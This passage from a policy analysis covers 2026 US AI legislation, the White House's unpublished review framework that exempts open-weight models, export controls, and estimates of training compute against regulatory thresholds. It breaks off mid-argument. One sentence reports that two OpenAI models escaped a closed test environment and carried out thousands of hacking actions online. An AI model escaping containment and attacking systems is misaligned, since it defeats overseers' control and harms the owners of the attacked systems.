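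The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws set no revenue minimum for ordinary frontier developers. Under the draft, the laboratory with no sales would have had no duties as a frontier developer, not even to report a safety incident. The July bill removed the revenue minimum from the lowest tier and used it, together with the spending test, to define the large tier. For open-weight developers, this change is probably the most important difference between the two texts, because an organisation that gives its models away may have little revenue.

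The July bill also split the draft's large tier in two. Under the draft, every developer with more than $500 million of revenue would have needed a licensed verification organisation, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. In the July bill, only very large developers need one, and other large developers can hire an ordinary auditor. The bill shortened the deadline for reporting most incidents from 15 days to 72 hours.

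The draft would have overridden state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models, but only for three years. The July bill overrides a narrower set of laws and has no end date.

The draft authorised grants for maintainers of widely used open-source software and required large frontier developers to give those maintainers access to AI models for security work. These measures concerned ordinary software, so they gave developers of open-weight models no exemption.

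The sponsors turned the draft's main safety provisions into a bill in seven weeks, which the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

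### The bills of late 2026 and open weights

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three newer proposals. In November, Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act, which sets minimum federal rules and adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that improve themselves (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version.

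Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy wrote the third proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. They had released an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

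*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills by the powers they give the government, not by the size of the developers they cover. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The government's powers would affect open-weight developers even without a special rule for them.

The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Under it, a developer could presumably publish its weights unless the government intervened. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The approving authority would have reason to be stricter with open-weight models, because withdrawing approval later would not affect copies already downloaded.

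The SAFE draft would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any internal or external use. The models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

Together, these rules could end open releases of the most capable models. An evaluator who expects users to remove a model's safeguards has to judge the model as if it had none, and a very capable model might never pass. Liability also discourages open releases, because the developer's possible costs have no clear limit if the rule covers modified copies.

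However, none of the powers that Hashim and colleagues describe is a ban on publishing weights. A model that remained safe enough without its safeguards could pass the tests, and most open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones. The effect on open-weight models depends on where the government sets its standards and how far developers are liable for other people's copies of their models. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

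## The White House exemption for American open-weight models

While Congress considers giving the government legal powers over dangerous models, the White House has set up a voluntary review of the most capable models. The review is based on an executive order from June 2026 and a framework that officials finished in August. The framework reportedly covers closed American models and exempts open-weight ones. The White House did not publish the framework, so the exemption is known only from press reports.

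### What the executive order provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model scores high enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

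The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help it choose "trusted partners" who receive the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order places the 30 days before release to the other trusted partners, so the public might have to wait longer than 30 days. Press reports usually describe the 30 days as a period before public release.

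That section of the order does not authorise a compulsory licence or approval for new models. Some people involved had wanted mandatory review, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, secured a voluntary review and the 30-day limit, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

The order does not mention open weights or the developer's nationality or size. On its own, it would cover an open-weight model that scored high enough on the benchmark. The exemption therefore came from the officials who wrote the framework.

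### What the press reported about the framework

On 4 August, officials went through the framework with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. According to people briefed on the meetings, cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks. Neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" has a clear definition. The framework also reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

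| Point | Executive order (official text) | Framework (press reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Score on a classified cyber benchmark | State-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
| Open-weight models | Not mentioned | Exempt |
| Developer's nationality | Not mentioned | American, in some reports |
| Developer's size | Not mentioned | No size test reported |
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |

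News reports differ on whether the exemption is limited to models made by US companies. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, described it as limited in this way. Axios and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported an exemption for open models in general.

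The difference has little effect within the framework, which by Ramkumar's account requests submissions only from the makers of closed US models. A Chinese open-weight model would escape review on either reading, and a Chinese laboratory has little reason to volunteer. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two Chinese open models. Nationality matters more for other measures the government could take against a model, such as trade restrictions.

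The exemption may not be permanent. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), in the Daily Signal, reports that officials told the companies they were considering adding open-weight models to the review. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays US press reports, adds that an exempt model might later need review if it achieved a breakthrough in capabilities.

### Secrecy

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. Officials defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying the document was still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that the benchmark might need to be secret but told Mitchell there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a public-records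 request for the framework.

On 9 September, a coalition of more than 25 organisations from left and right asked Trump to publish the White House's AI framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It is unclear whether the exemption remained unchanged in December, since officials can amend a private document without announcing it.

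The secrecy is awkward for the developers the exemption is supposed to help. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) reports that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to, and that some feared customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". An exemption from a voluntary test can put developers at a disadvantage if buyers treat the test as a mark of quality.

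### How voluntary the review is

The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as a voluntary framework with mandatory implications. Events that summer support this description. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time.

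The order's disclaimer about licensing did not prevent this, because the disclaimer limits only what the section on frontier models authorises, and the Commerce Department was using its export powers.

Two people told CNBC that in July the administration began deciding which organisations could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The administration had also asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, especially if safety concerns arose later. OpenAI delayed a set of new tools until the framework was ready.

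The review is still not legally binding, but a company that has seen the government force a competitor's product offline has a strong reason to cooperate. That makes the exemption more valuable to open-weight developers than it would be if closed developers could safely ignore the review. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described the arrangement to Nolan as a "de facto licensing regime".

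### Two models of equal ability

The framework's trigger is more closely related to the danger a model poses than training compute or revenue is. It could cover a small, specialised model that is very good at hacking, the kind Newsom said California's SB 1047 would miss. It also has no developer-size test, so it would cover a ten-person laboratory with an outstanding closed model, but Ramkumar reported that it might not cover Meta and SpaceX if their models were less capable.

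A capability test is harder to plan for than a compute threshold, because a developer cannot calculate its model's score on a secret benchmark. This is presumably why the order lets developers ask whether a model is covered. "State-of-the-art" is also a relative standard, so a model covered in August could fall behind its rivals by the following spring and no longer be covered, even though it would be just as useful to a criminal.

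Suppose two American companies train models that are equally good at finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in the software hospitals use for patient records. One plans to sell access through its own servers, and the other plans to publish the weights.

The first company submits its model shortly before launch. During the review, the government tests the model, which stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. The company also limits its own employees' access. If the maker of the hospital software is among the trusted partners, it can use the model to find and fix the flaw before the public gets access. After the launch, the company can still block abusive customers, add filters or withdraw the model.

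The second company can publish its weights without any of these steps. The software maker gets the model on the same day as the attackers. If the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the company cannot recall the copies. State laws may still require a report or a safety framework if the model exceeds their compute threshold, but they do not give defenders early access.

The early-access period would be more valuable for an open-weight model, because its release cannot be reversed. The EU AI Act's open-source exemption ends once a model poses systemic risk, whereas the White House exemption affects only models capable enough that they would otherwise be covered.

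Before release, the two models do not differ in any way that affects safety. Each is a file on a company's computers, and the exemption for one of them depends on whether its developer intends to publish the weights. The press reports do not explain how officials would treat a company that sold access in January and published the weights in June, a case the FRONTIER Act addresses directly.

Some of the danger arises before release. Two OpenAI models that escaped a closed test environment in July carried out 17,600 hacking actions on the internet in five days, according to a Hugging Face analysis that Mitchell cites. An open-weight model could do the same during testing. The framework's security rules for models under review would help, but they reportedly apply only to closed models.

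### The argument for the exemption

Supporters of open weights worry that restrictions would leave the market to China. Chinese laboratories are now the default source of open-weight models worldwide, according to *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026 by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. If American developers release fewer open-weight models, people who want a model they can run themselves will probably download a Chinese one. Dahlkamp and colleagues describe the framework as an attempt to limit security risks without regulating so heavily that the United States loses the race.

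In July 2026, as the administration considered restricting open-weight models, Nvidia organised an open letter in their defence. According to the letter, as quoted by Masnick (2026) in Techdirt, open weights let many organisations build on advanced models, which creates competition and lowers costs. They also let customers control their own data and avoid depending on one supplier. OpenAI and Google signed the letter a few days after it came out.

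Any company with servers can offer an open-weight model to customers, and the Manhattan Institute notes that competition between these hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Open weights also let outside researchers examine a model's internal workings and test it without the developer's permission.

Nvidia has a commercial interest in open-weight models, since it is a leading developer of them and sells the chips needed to run them. That does not make the letter's arguments wrong, but they are arguments against a ban, and the framework offers a voluntary test of up to 30 days. After a month's delay, customers would still have the low price and control over the models, and researchers would get the same weights.

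Anthropic, which had not released any open-weight models, did not sign. According to Masnick, the company says it opposes a ban on such models. Masnick argues that the limits it favours would still remove what makes them useful. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it too has a commercial interest in the outcome.

### The argument against it

The main objection to the exemption is that nobody can recall published weights. The only reliable time to find a serious problem is therefore before publication, which is when it applies.

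The exemption changes the result only when an open model is among the best at hacking, because the capability threshold already leaves out models well below the state of the art. The argument that open models are not yet dangerous enough to matter therefore does not justify the exemption, even though Dahlkamp and colleagues wrote in August that open models did not offer the same advanced capabilities as the top US models.

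A better, practical defence is that an American developer who had to wait a month would be competing with Chinese developers who did not, and the wait would make the world no safer if an equally capable Chinese model came out in the meantime. This is persuasive when such a model exists, but if the American model would be the first of its kind, a review could give defenders a head start.

The exemption may also help foreign companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, an AI adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that the framework's treatment of open models could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration feared a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

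### A safe harbour in return for open releases

The Manhattan Institute's proposal would encourage open releases but keep a safety test. The leading laboratories have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that they can cooperate against security threats, including foreign companies that steal or distil their models. Under the proposal, a laboratory would receive this "safe harbor" only if it released capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each version had passed an independent risk evaluation.

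A laboratory could keep all its weights private but would then lack the antitrust protection. The protection would not extend to other laws, so a person injured by a defective product could still sue.

The predictable release schedule addresses a weakness of American open models. The Institute argues that developers turn to Chinese models partly because US releases are voluntary and one-off, which makes it hard to plan a product around the next version. It also cites independent tests in which Chinese models were far easier to hijack than American ones.

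The White House framework exempts open models, but under this proposal independent evaluators would test them. The proposal could still fail in two ways. If the evaluators were strict, a laboratory might keep the antitrust protection while few of its models qualified for release. If "capable" were defined too loosely, laboratories could meet the schedule with models nobody wanted.

### What export controls can reach

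Export controls let a government require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods or technology abroad. They can work on closed models, as the directive to Anthropic showed, because one company controls access, and they can work on weights that a developer has not yet published. Khawam argues that controls can still reduce the risks once the weights are public, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

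Chips are one plausible chokepoint, because running a large model for many users takes a lot of advanced hardware, which officials can stop at a border. Companies that host models are another. In 2025 the administration considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach, according to Axios. It also weighed putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that US companies need a licence to deal with. By mid-October 2026 it had not listed any of them over open-weight models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026).

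These measures affect companies much more than individuals. A bank would probably stop using a model that its hosting company could no longer legally offer, but a hacker with a copy on a private computer could keep using it.

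## Which models and developers each threshold reaches

Training compute, training cost, revenue and spending divide AI developers in very different ways. Outsiders can estimate all four, but they cannot check a model against the White House's classified benchmark.

### Estimating training compute

As a formula, the rule of thumb for training compute is:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

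For each token, every active parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust that parameter.

Only active parameters count because many recent models contain "experts", groups of parameters, and use only some of them for each token. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. Of its 2.78 trillion parameters, 104.2 billion are active at a time, according to the newsletter article *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

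Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token because it isn't split into experts. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, lists the same figure.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released later that year, is larger than Llama, with 671 billion parameters, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the online guide *DeepSeek V4*. Training took an estimated 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of Llama's total.

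The table adds four open-weight models from 2026.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32 billion | 30.5 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | Unknown | Unknown |
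| Amazon Ergo | 55 billion | Unknown | Unknown |

The figure for Kimi K2.5 combines two rounds of training. Moonshot trained the original K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens (Kimi Team, *Kimi K2*, 2025), then trained it on another 15 trillion to produce K2.5 (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated pre-training compute is only 3% below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the estimate uses the parameter and token counts in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It leaves out the later stages, in which DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then taught a single model to imitate them. For an earlier model, V3.2, the later stages used more than 10% as much compute as pre-training, according to *DeepSeek V4*. A similar share would bring V4-Pro to about 1.07 × 10^25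 operations, so it probably exceeds the threshold. But when one model is trained to imitate a larger "parent" model, a process called distillation, the European Commission lets developers exclude the parent's training from the total, and it is unclear how that rule applies to specialists of the same size.

Kimi K3 would pass the EU threshold of 10^25 operations with 16 trillion training tokens. Moonshot used almost twice that many for K2.5, so K3 is very probably over the threshold. K3 would need 160 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold of 10^26 through pre-training alone. Amazon's Ergo would need about 30 trillion tokens to pass 10^25 and 300 trillion to pass 10^26.

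### What DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek's technical report put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

This figure leaves out salaries, data and the price of the chips. It also excludes earlier research and trial runs, as DeepSeek pointed out. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. At Epoch AI's figure of $24,000 to $48,000 per H100, including servers and networking, the cluster would have cost roughly $50 million to $100 million. DeepSeek could reuse the cluster for other models, so charging its whole price to V3 would also be misleading.

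DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would have counted much the same costs, because both priced the computing for a training run at market rates. V3 reached about 6% of their $100 million threshold and 3% of their compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act's $1 billion spending threshold also includes research, failed experiments and salaries, so the V3 figure is almost no help in working out whether DeepSeek would reach it.

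V3's figures also give a price per operation. At that price, 10^25 operations cost about $17 million and 10^26 cost about $170 million.

### Five developers

The next table applies the thresholds to four real developers and an invented one. xAI is a large laboratory that released Grok-3 in February 2025 without publishing the weights. Epoch AI estimates that training the model took 4.6 × 10^26 operations. Amazon is a rich company that gives model weights away, and DeepSeek is a foreign open-weight developer. The invented developer is a laboratory with no revenue that has spent $3 billion on AI, including $300 million on computing for a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations.

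The downstream modifier is Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor built its Composer 2 model from Kimi, according to Fortune (2026). Cursor employee Lee Robinson wrote in March 2026 that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training, according to a Digital Applied (2026) blog post. If the base was Kimi K2.5, which was trained with 5.9 × 10^24 operations, Cursor added about 1.8 × 10^25, for a total of about 2.3 × 10^25.

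| Developer | Over 10^25 operations? | Over 10^26? | Training cost over $100 million? | Yearly revenue over $500 million? | AI spending of $1 billion in 36 months? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Very probably | Very probably | Very probably |
| Amazon | Unknown | Unknown; improbable for Ergo | Unknown | Yes | Very probably |
| Invented laboratory | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Probably, narrowly | No, for V4-Pro | No, for V4-Pro | Unknown | Unknown |
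| Cursor in early 2026 | Probably | No, for Composer 2 | No, for Composer 2 | Unknown | Unknown |

The training costs for xAI, DeepSeek and Cursor are estimated from the price per operation of training DeepSeek's V3. At that price, V4-Pro's pre-training would have cost about $16 million, Cursor's own training about $30 million, and Grok-3's training about $780 million. Grok-3's cost would exceed $100 million even if xAI paid far less per operation than DeepSeek.

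Cursor's annualised revenue had reportedly passed $1 billion by November 2025. Companies usually calculate this figure by multiplying one recent month's revenue by twelve. California counts actual revenue for the calendar year, which could have been much lower because Cursor grew quickly in 2025.

A developer marked "yes" in the table does not always have a duty under the law. California, New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act apply their financial thresholds only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Amazon's revenue is far above $500 million, but Amazon is a large frontier developer only if it has trained such a model. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, which ends in mid-2025, includes none from Amazon.

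Among the five, xAI very probably has the full duties in California. The invented laboratory has only the basic duties there and would be in the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier, because it has no revenue. On these estimates, V4-Pro creates no duties for DeepSeek under the American laws, and Composer 2 creates none for Cursor.

The EU's lower threshold gives a different result. Composer 2 would count as a new model because Cursor used about three times as much computing as the original developer, and the Commission treats a modified model as new above one third. If Composer 2 is general enough to be a general-purpose model, Cursor would be the provider of a model presumed to pose systemic risk. This would still be true if Robinson meant only the original K2 as the base, which would make the total about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Moonshot, which developed the K2.5 model that Cursor started from, would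 be below the threshold.

Moonshot could therefore claim the open-source exemption for K2.5 if it meets the other conditions. According to Digital Applied, the licence requires companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. The Commission's guidelines allow licences to require credit, so this condition is probably acceptable.

### How many models will cross the thresholds

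Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models above 10^25 operations by mid-2025, and 22 others that might have been above it. Only two on the list, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26, and Epoch AI labels the Opus 4 estimate speculative.

Two forecasts from the spring of 2025 predicted that these numbers would rise quickly. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) started with the total compute used for AI worldwide, which they expected to grow about fourfold each year. They assumed that training released models would use 40% of it in 2025 and 2026 and 30% afterwards. They divided this share among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest typically used about 90% of the training compute. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the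 uncertain inputs.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) started with the largest training run, projecting how much developers would invest in it, how fast chips would improve and how long training would last. It then estimated how many models would appear each year and how much less compute most of them would use than the largest. The median scenario continues past trends. In the conservative scenario, investment stalls once the clusters then under construction are finished. In the aggressive scenario, investment in a single cluster reaches about $1 trillion by 2030.

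| Threshold and date | Kumar and Manning: median (90% range) | Epoch AI: median scenario (range of scenarios) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25, end of 2026 | 77 (51–119) | – |
| 10^25, end of 2028 | 165 (103–306) | – |
| 10^26, end of 2026 | 24 (12–38) | About 30 (10–80) |
| 10^26, end of 2028 | 81 (45–148) | – |
| 10^26, start of 2030 | – | Over 200 (60–500) |

The two forecasts agree fairly well for the end of 2026, but they are not independent, because both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models. A model qualifies for the database if it is widely cited, widely used, expensive, record-breaking or historically important. These criteria capture most models near the frontier but miss many smaller ones, so the counts for 10^25 will become less complete as the frontier moves away from that level. Epoch AI estimated that the true number of models a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the largest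 could be four or more times the number in the database.

The mid-2025 count of 33 was on course for Kumar and Manning's forecast of 32 to 64 by the end of that year, but it is little evidence of how accurate the forecasts for the end of 2026 will be. Kumar and Manning also tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and all the actual counts fell within their 90% ranges, though some of those ranges were wide. For 2023, the range for models above 10^23 operations was 36 to 128, and the actual count was 54.

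Both forecasts count models rather than regulated companies. One developer may release several models above a threshold, and some models never reach the European or American market. Kumar and Manning also left out companies such as Cursor that modify other developers' models. Epoch AI counted DeepSeek-V3 and R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek made from V3, as one model because they share a pre-training run.

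Regulators could keep the number of covered models stable by setting the threshold relative to the largest model so far. Kumar and Manning estimated that from 2025 to 2028, 14 to 16 new models a year would be within a factor of ten of the largest, with almost no growth in that number. But a model could drop out of the rules because a rival trained a bigger one, without becoming any less dangerous. A relative threshold suits a regulator with few staff better than it suits a law about a fixed danger, such as help with biological weapons.

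### Why equal compute does not mean equal ability

#### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Moonshot estimates that K3's design and training are about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. Epoch AI cites estimates that efficiency across the industry improves between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold each year. At those rates, matching a model that once needed 10^26 operations would take between 3.1 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^24 operations two years later. At the faster rate, the new model would fall below the EU's threshold as well as the American one.

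#### Cheaper chips

Epoch AI expected the computing available per dollar to grow about 1.3-fold a year. At DeepSeek's price, 10^26 operations cost about $170 million at the end of 2024, and that growth would bring the cost below $100 million in about two years. SB 1047 would then have begun to exempt models that met its compute condition but fell below its $100 million cost threshold.

Some of the saving comes from using less precise numbers. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The thresholds count both kinds of operation equally, and the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act covers "integer or floating-point operations" of any precision. A developer that switches to 8-bit training can therefore reach a compute threshold for less money.

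#### Distillation

The American start-up Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune. Estimating Inkling's training compute by multiplying its parameters by its training tokens would leave out the computing used to train K2.5 and to generate the data.

#### Reinforcement learning

The formula works poorly for reinforcement learning. The model first generates many attempts at a task, which takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and is then trained on some of them. Counting only the tokens used for training misses the discarded attempts. Developers also run programs and tools alongside the model. For example, Moonshot created 51.2 million isolated test environments while training and evaluating K3.

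California's law and the European Commission's guidelines both count this later training, so it is more a source of error in outsiders' estimates than a gap in the rules. Its size relative to pre-training can vary enormously. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1% of pre-training compute. By that measure, Cursor's figure for Composer 2 would be about 300%.

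#### Computing at the time of use

Using more computation per answer can partly make up for a smaller training run. DeepSeek trained its smaller V4-Flash model on 32 trillion tokens with 13 billion active parameters, which gives about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, a quarter of the EU threshold. In DeepSeek's own tests, Flash at maximum effort matched GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on reasoning, but it scored lower than V4-Pro on knowledge and on the hardest tasks for AI agents.

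*Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed existing compute thresholds and found that none imposes a duty based on the computing used to run a model after its release. *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that dangerous amounts of this computing may require large data centres that governments could monitor. If the model is open-weight, the data centre's owner may have no connection to the developer, so a duty on the developer would not apply to that owner.

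### First filter or poor proxy

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute works as a first filter. As Kumar and Manning summarise the argument, a threshold identifies models that may be risky, though not necessarily dangerous, so that regulators can look at them more closely. Compute correlates with ability and is easier to measure than other inputs, such as data quality.

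Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, rejected hard-coded thresholds the same year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her as calling the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

The two positions are closer than they look, since a filter can work even if compute is only loosely related to risk. The type of error matters, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some paperwork or run a test, while a dangerous model below it may get no attention at all. Llama 3.1 405B is now an example of the first error, since it remains above 10^25 FLOP although newer models trained with a quarter of its compute perform better.

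DeepSeek's R1 is good evidence for Hooker's argument. It performed close to the frontier models of early 2025, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), though DeepSeek built it on V3, which was trained with only a third of the compute set by the EU's threshold. This does not prove that R1 was dangerous, but the threshold is supposed to indicate ability.

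Kimi K3 is harder to interpret because Moonshot's success with it owes something to more compute as well as to better use of it. In July 2026, K3 became the first open model to beat every closed one on a blind coding leaderboard, though early assessments put it level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and behind the best closed models of that month. Moonshot has only about 300 employees, and The Decoder reported an argument that K3 is a sign that a small laboratory can make up for scarce computing with better methods. But Moonshot argues in its technical report that open models had neglected pre-training and would fall further behind unless developers scaled it up, and K3 has more than three times as many active parameters as K2.5.

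For K3, the level at which these laws set their thresholds matters more than their choice of compute as the measure. K3 very probably exceeded the EU threshold and probably fell below the American one. The European Commission can also correct a mistake by designating a model below 10^25, whereas California's officials cannot add any models.

Some of the apparent evidence that compute predicts a language model's ability is circular. When a developer publishes too little information, Epoch AI often estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores, using the relationship between the two in other models. These estimates are also imprecise, and were off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute. The method put Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese open-weight model, at 1.5 × 10^25 operations, above the EU threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24.

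Later work has mostly tried to repair thresholds. According to *Beyond Training*, Pistillo and Villalobos identified four ways to reach frontier abilities while staying below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, or using more computing for each answer. The most detailed technical defence of the EU's regime discussed in *Beyond Training* proposes counting a model's cumulative training compute and updating the threshold, but treats enforcement at the time of use as an open problem.

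Proposals for international treaties differ widely on where to set compute thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would ban models above a set amount of training compute, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The strictest would have banned DeepSeek-V3. It also sets a separate limit of 10^23 operations for training after the first stage, which covers models that developers improve mainly through reinforcement learning.

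Compute is a reasonable first filter if officials can lower the threshold and add individual models that fall below it. Without those powers, Hooker's objection gets stronger, because the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year.

### Measuring, checking and avoiding each trigger

| Trigger | Can the developer know in advance? | What an authority can check | How a developer could stay below |
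|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, within a margin | Chip-hours, parameters and tokens | Distil, or use more computing per answer |
| Training cost | Yes, if the law fixes the price at the start | Chip-hours and market prices | Wait for cheaper computing |
| Revenue | Yes, if the law counts a past year | Company accounts | Delay sales or give the model away |
| Development spending | Mostly | Accounts and records of shared costs | Use free computing, or assign costs to serving customers |

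Reinforcement learning makes compute and cost harder to estimate precisely in advance, because a developer may keep training as long as the model keeps improving. A model as close to the threshold as V4-Pro could cross it during the last few per cent of training.

Checking compute from outside is much harder. An authority that knew only V3's 2.788 million chip-hours would have to guess how fast the chips ran. Epoch AI assumes that large training runs achieve 20% to 60% of a chip's maximum speed. At the H100's speed, that gives between 2 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 operations with 16-bit numbers, and up to 1.2 × 10^25 with 8-bit numbers. The top of that range is above the EU's threshold, even though the estimate from parameters and tokens is only 3.3 × 10^24. Anyone can count an open-weight model's parameters, so the developer mainly needs to disclose the number of training tokens.

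Some of the treaty proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* also limit the processing speed of a group of chips, measured in operations per second. Inspectors could check this speed before anyone trained a model. The limit would cover even data centres that never train models, so it would be much broader than any of the AI laws.

A revenue threshold is the easiest to verify, but a laboratory with no sales stays below it even if it reports its finances accurately. It is harder to stay below a spending threshold without giving up the research, though an authority would have to examine how the company divides its costs.

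Open weights create another way to stay below a compute threshold, because unrelated companies can split the training. If one company publishes a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations and another trains it with 6 × 10^25 more, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 exceeds California's threshold. But neither company used that much itself, so probably neither is a frontier developer under California's law. Rules that combine the figures of affiliated companies would not change this, because the two are unrelated. In the EU, the whole total counts, and the company that finished the model would have to notify the Commission.

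## Whether the reasons for exempting free software apply to open-weight models

EU liability and product security law spares most volunteers who publish free software, and the EU AI Act gives the developers of some open-weight models similar relief. The case for treating the two alike is an argument from analogy:

1. The makers of free software earn nothing from it.
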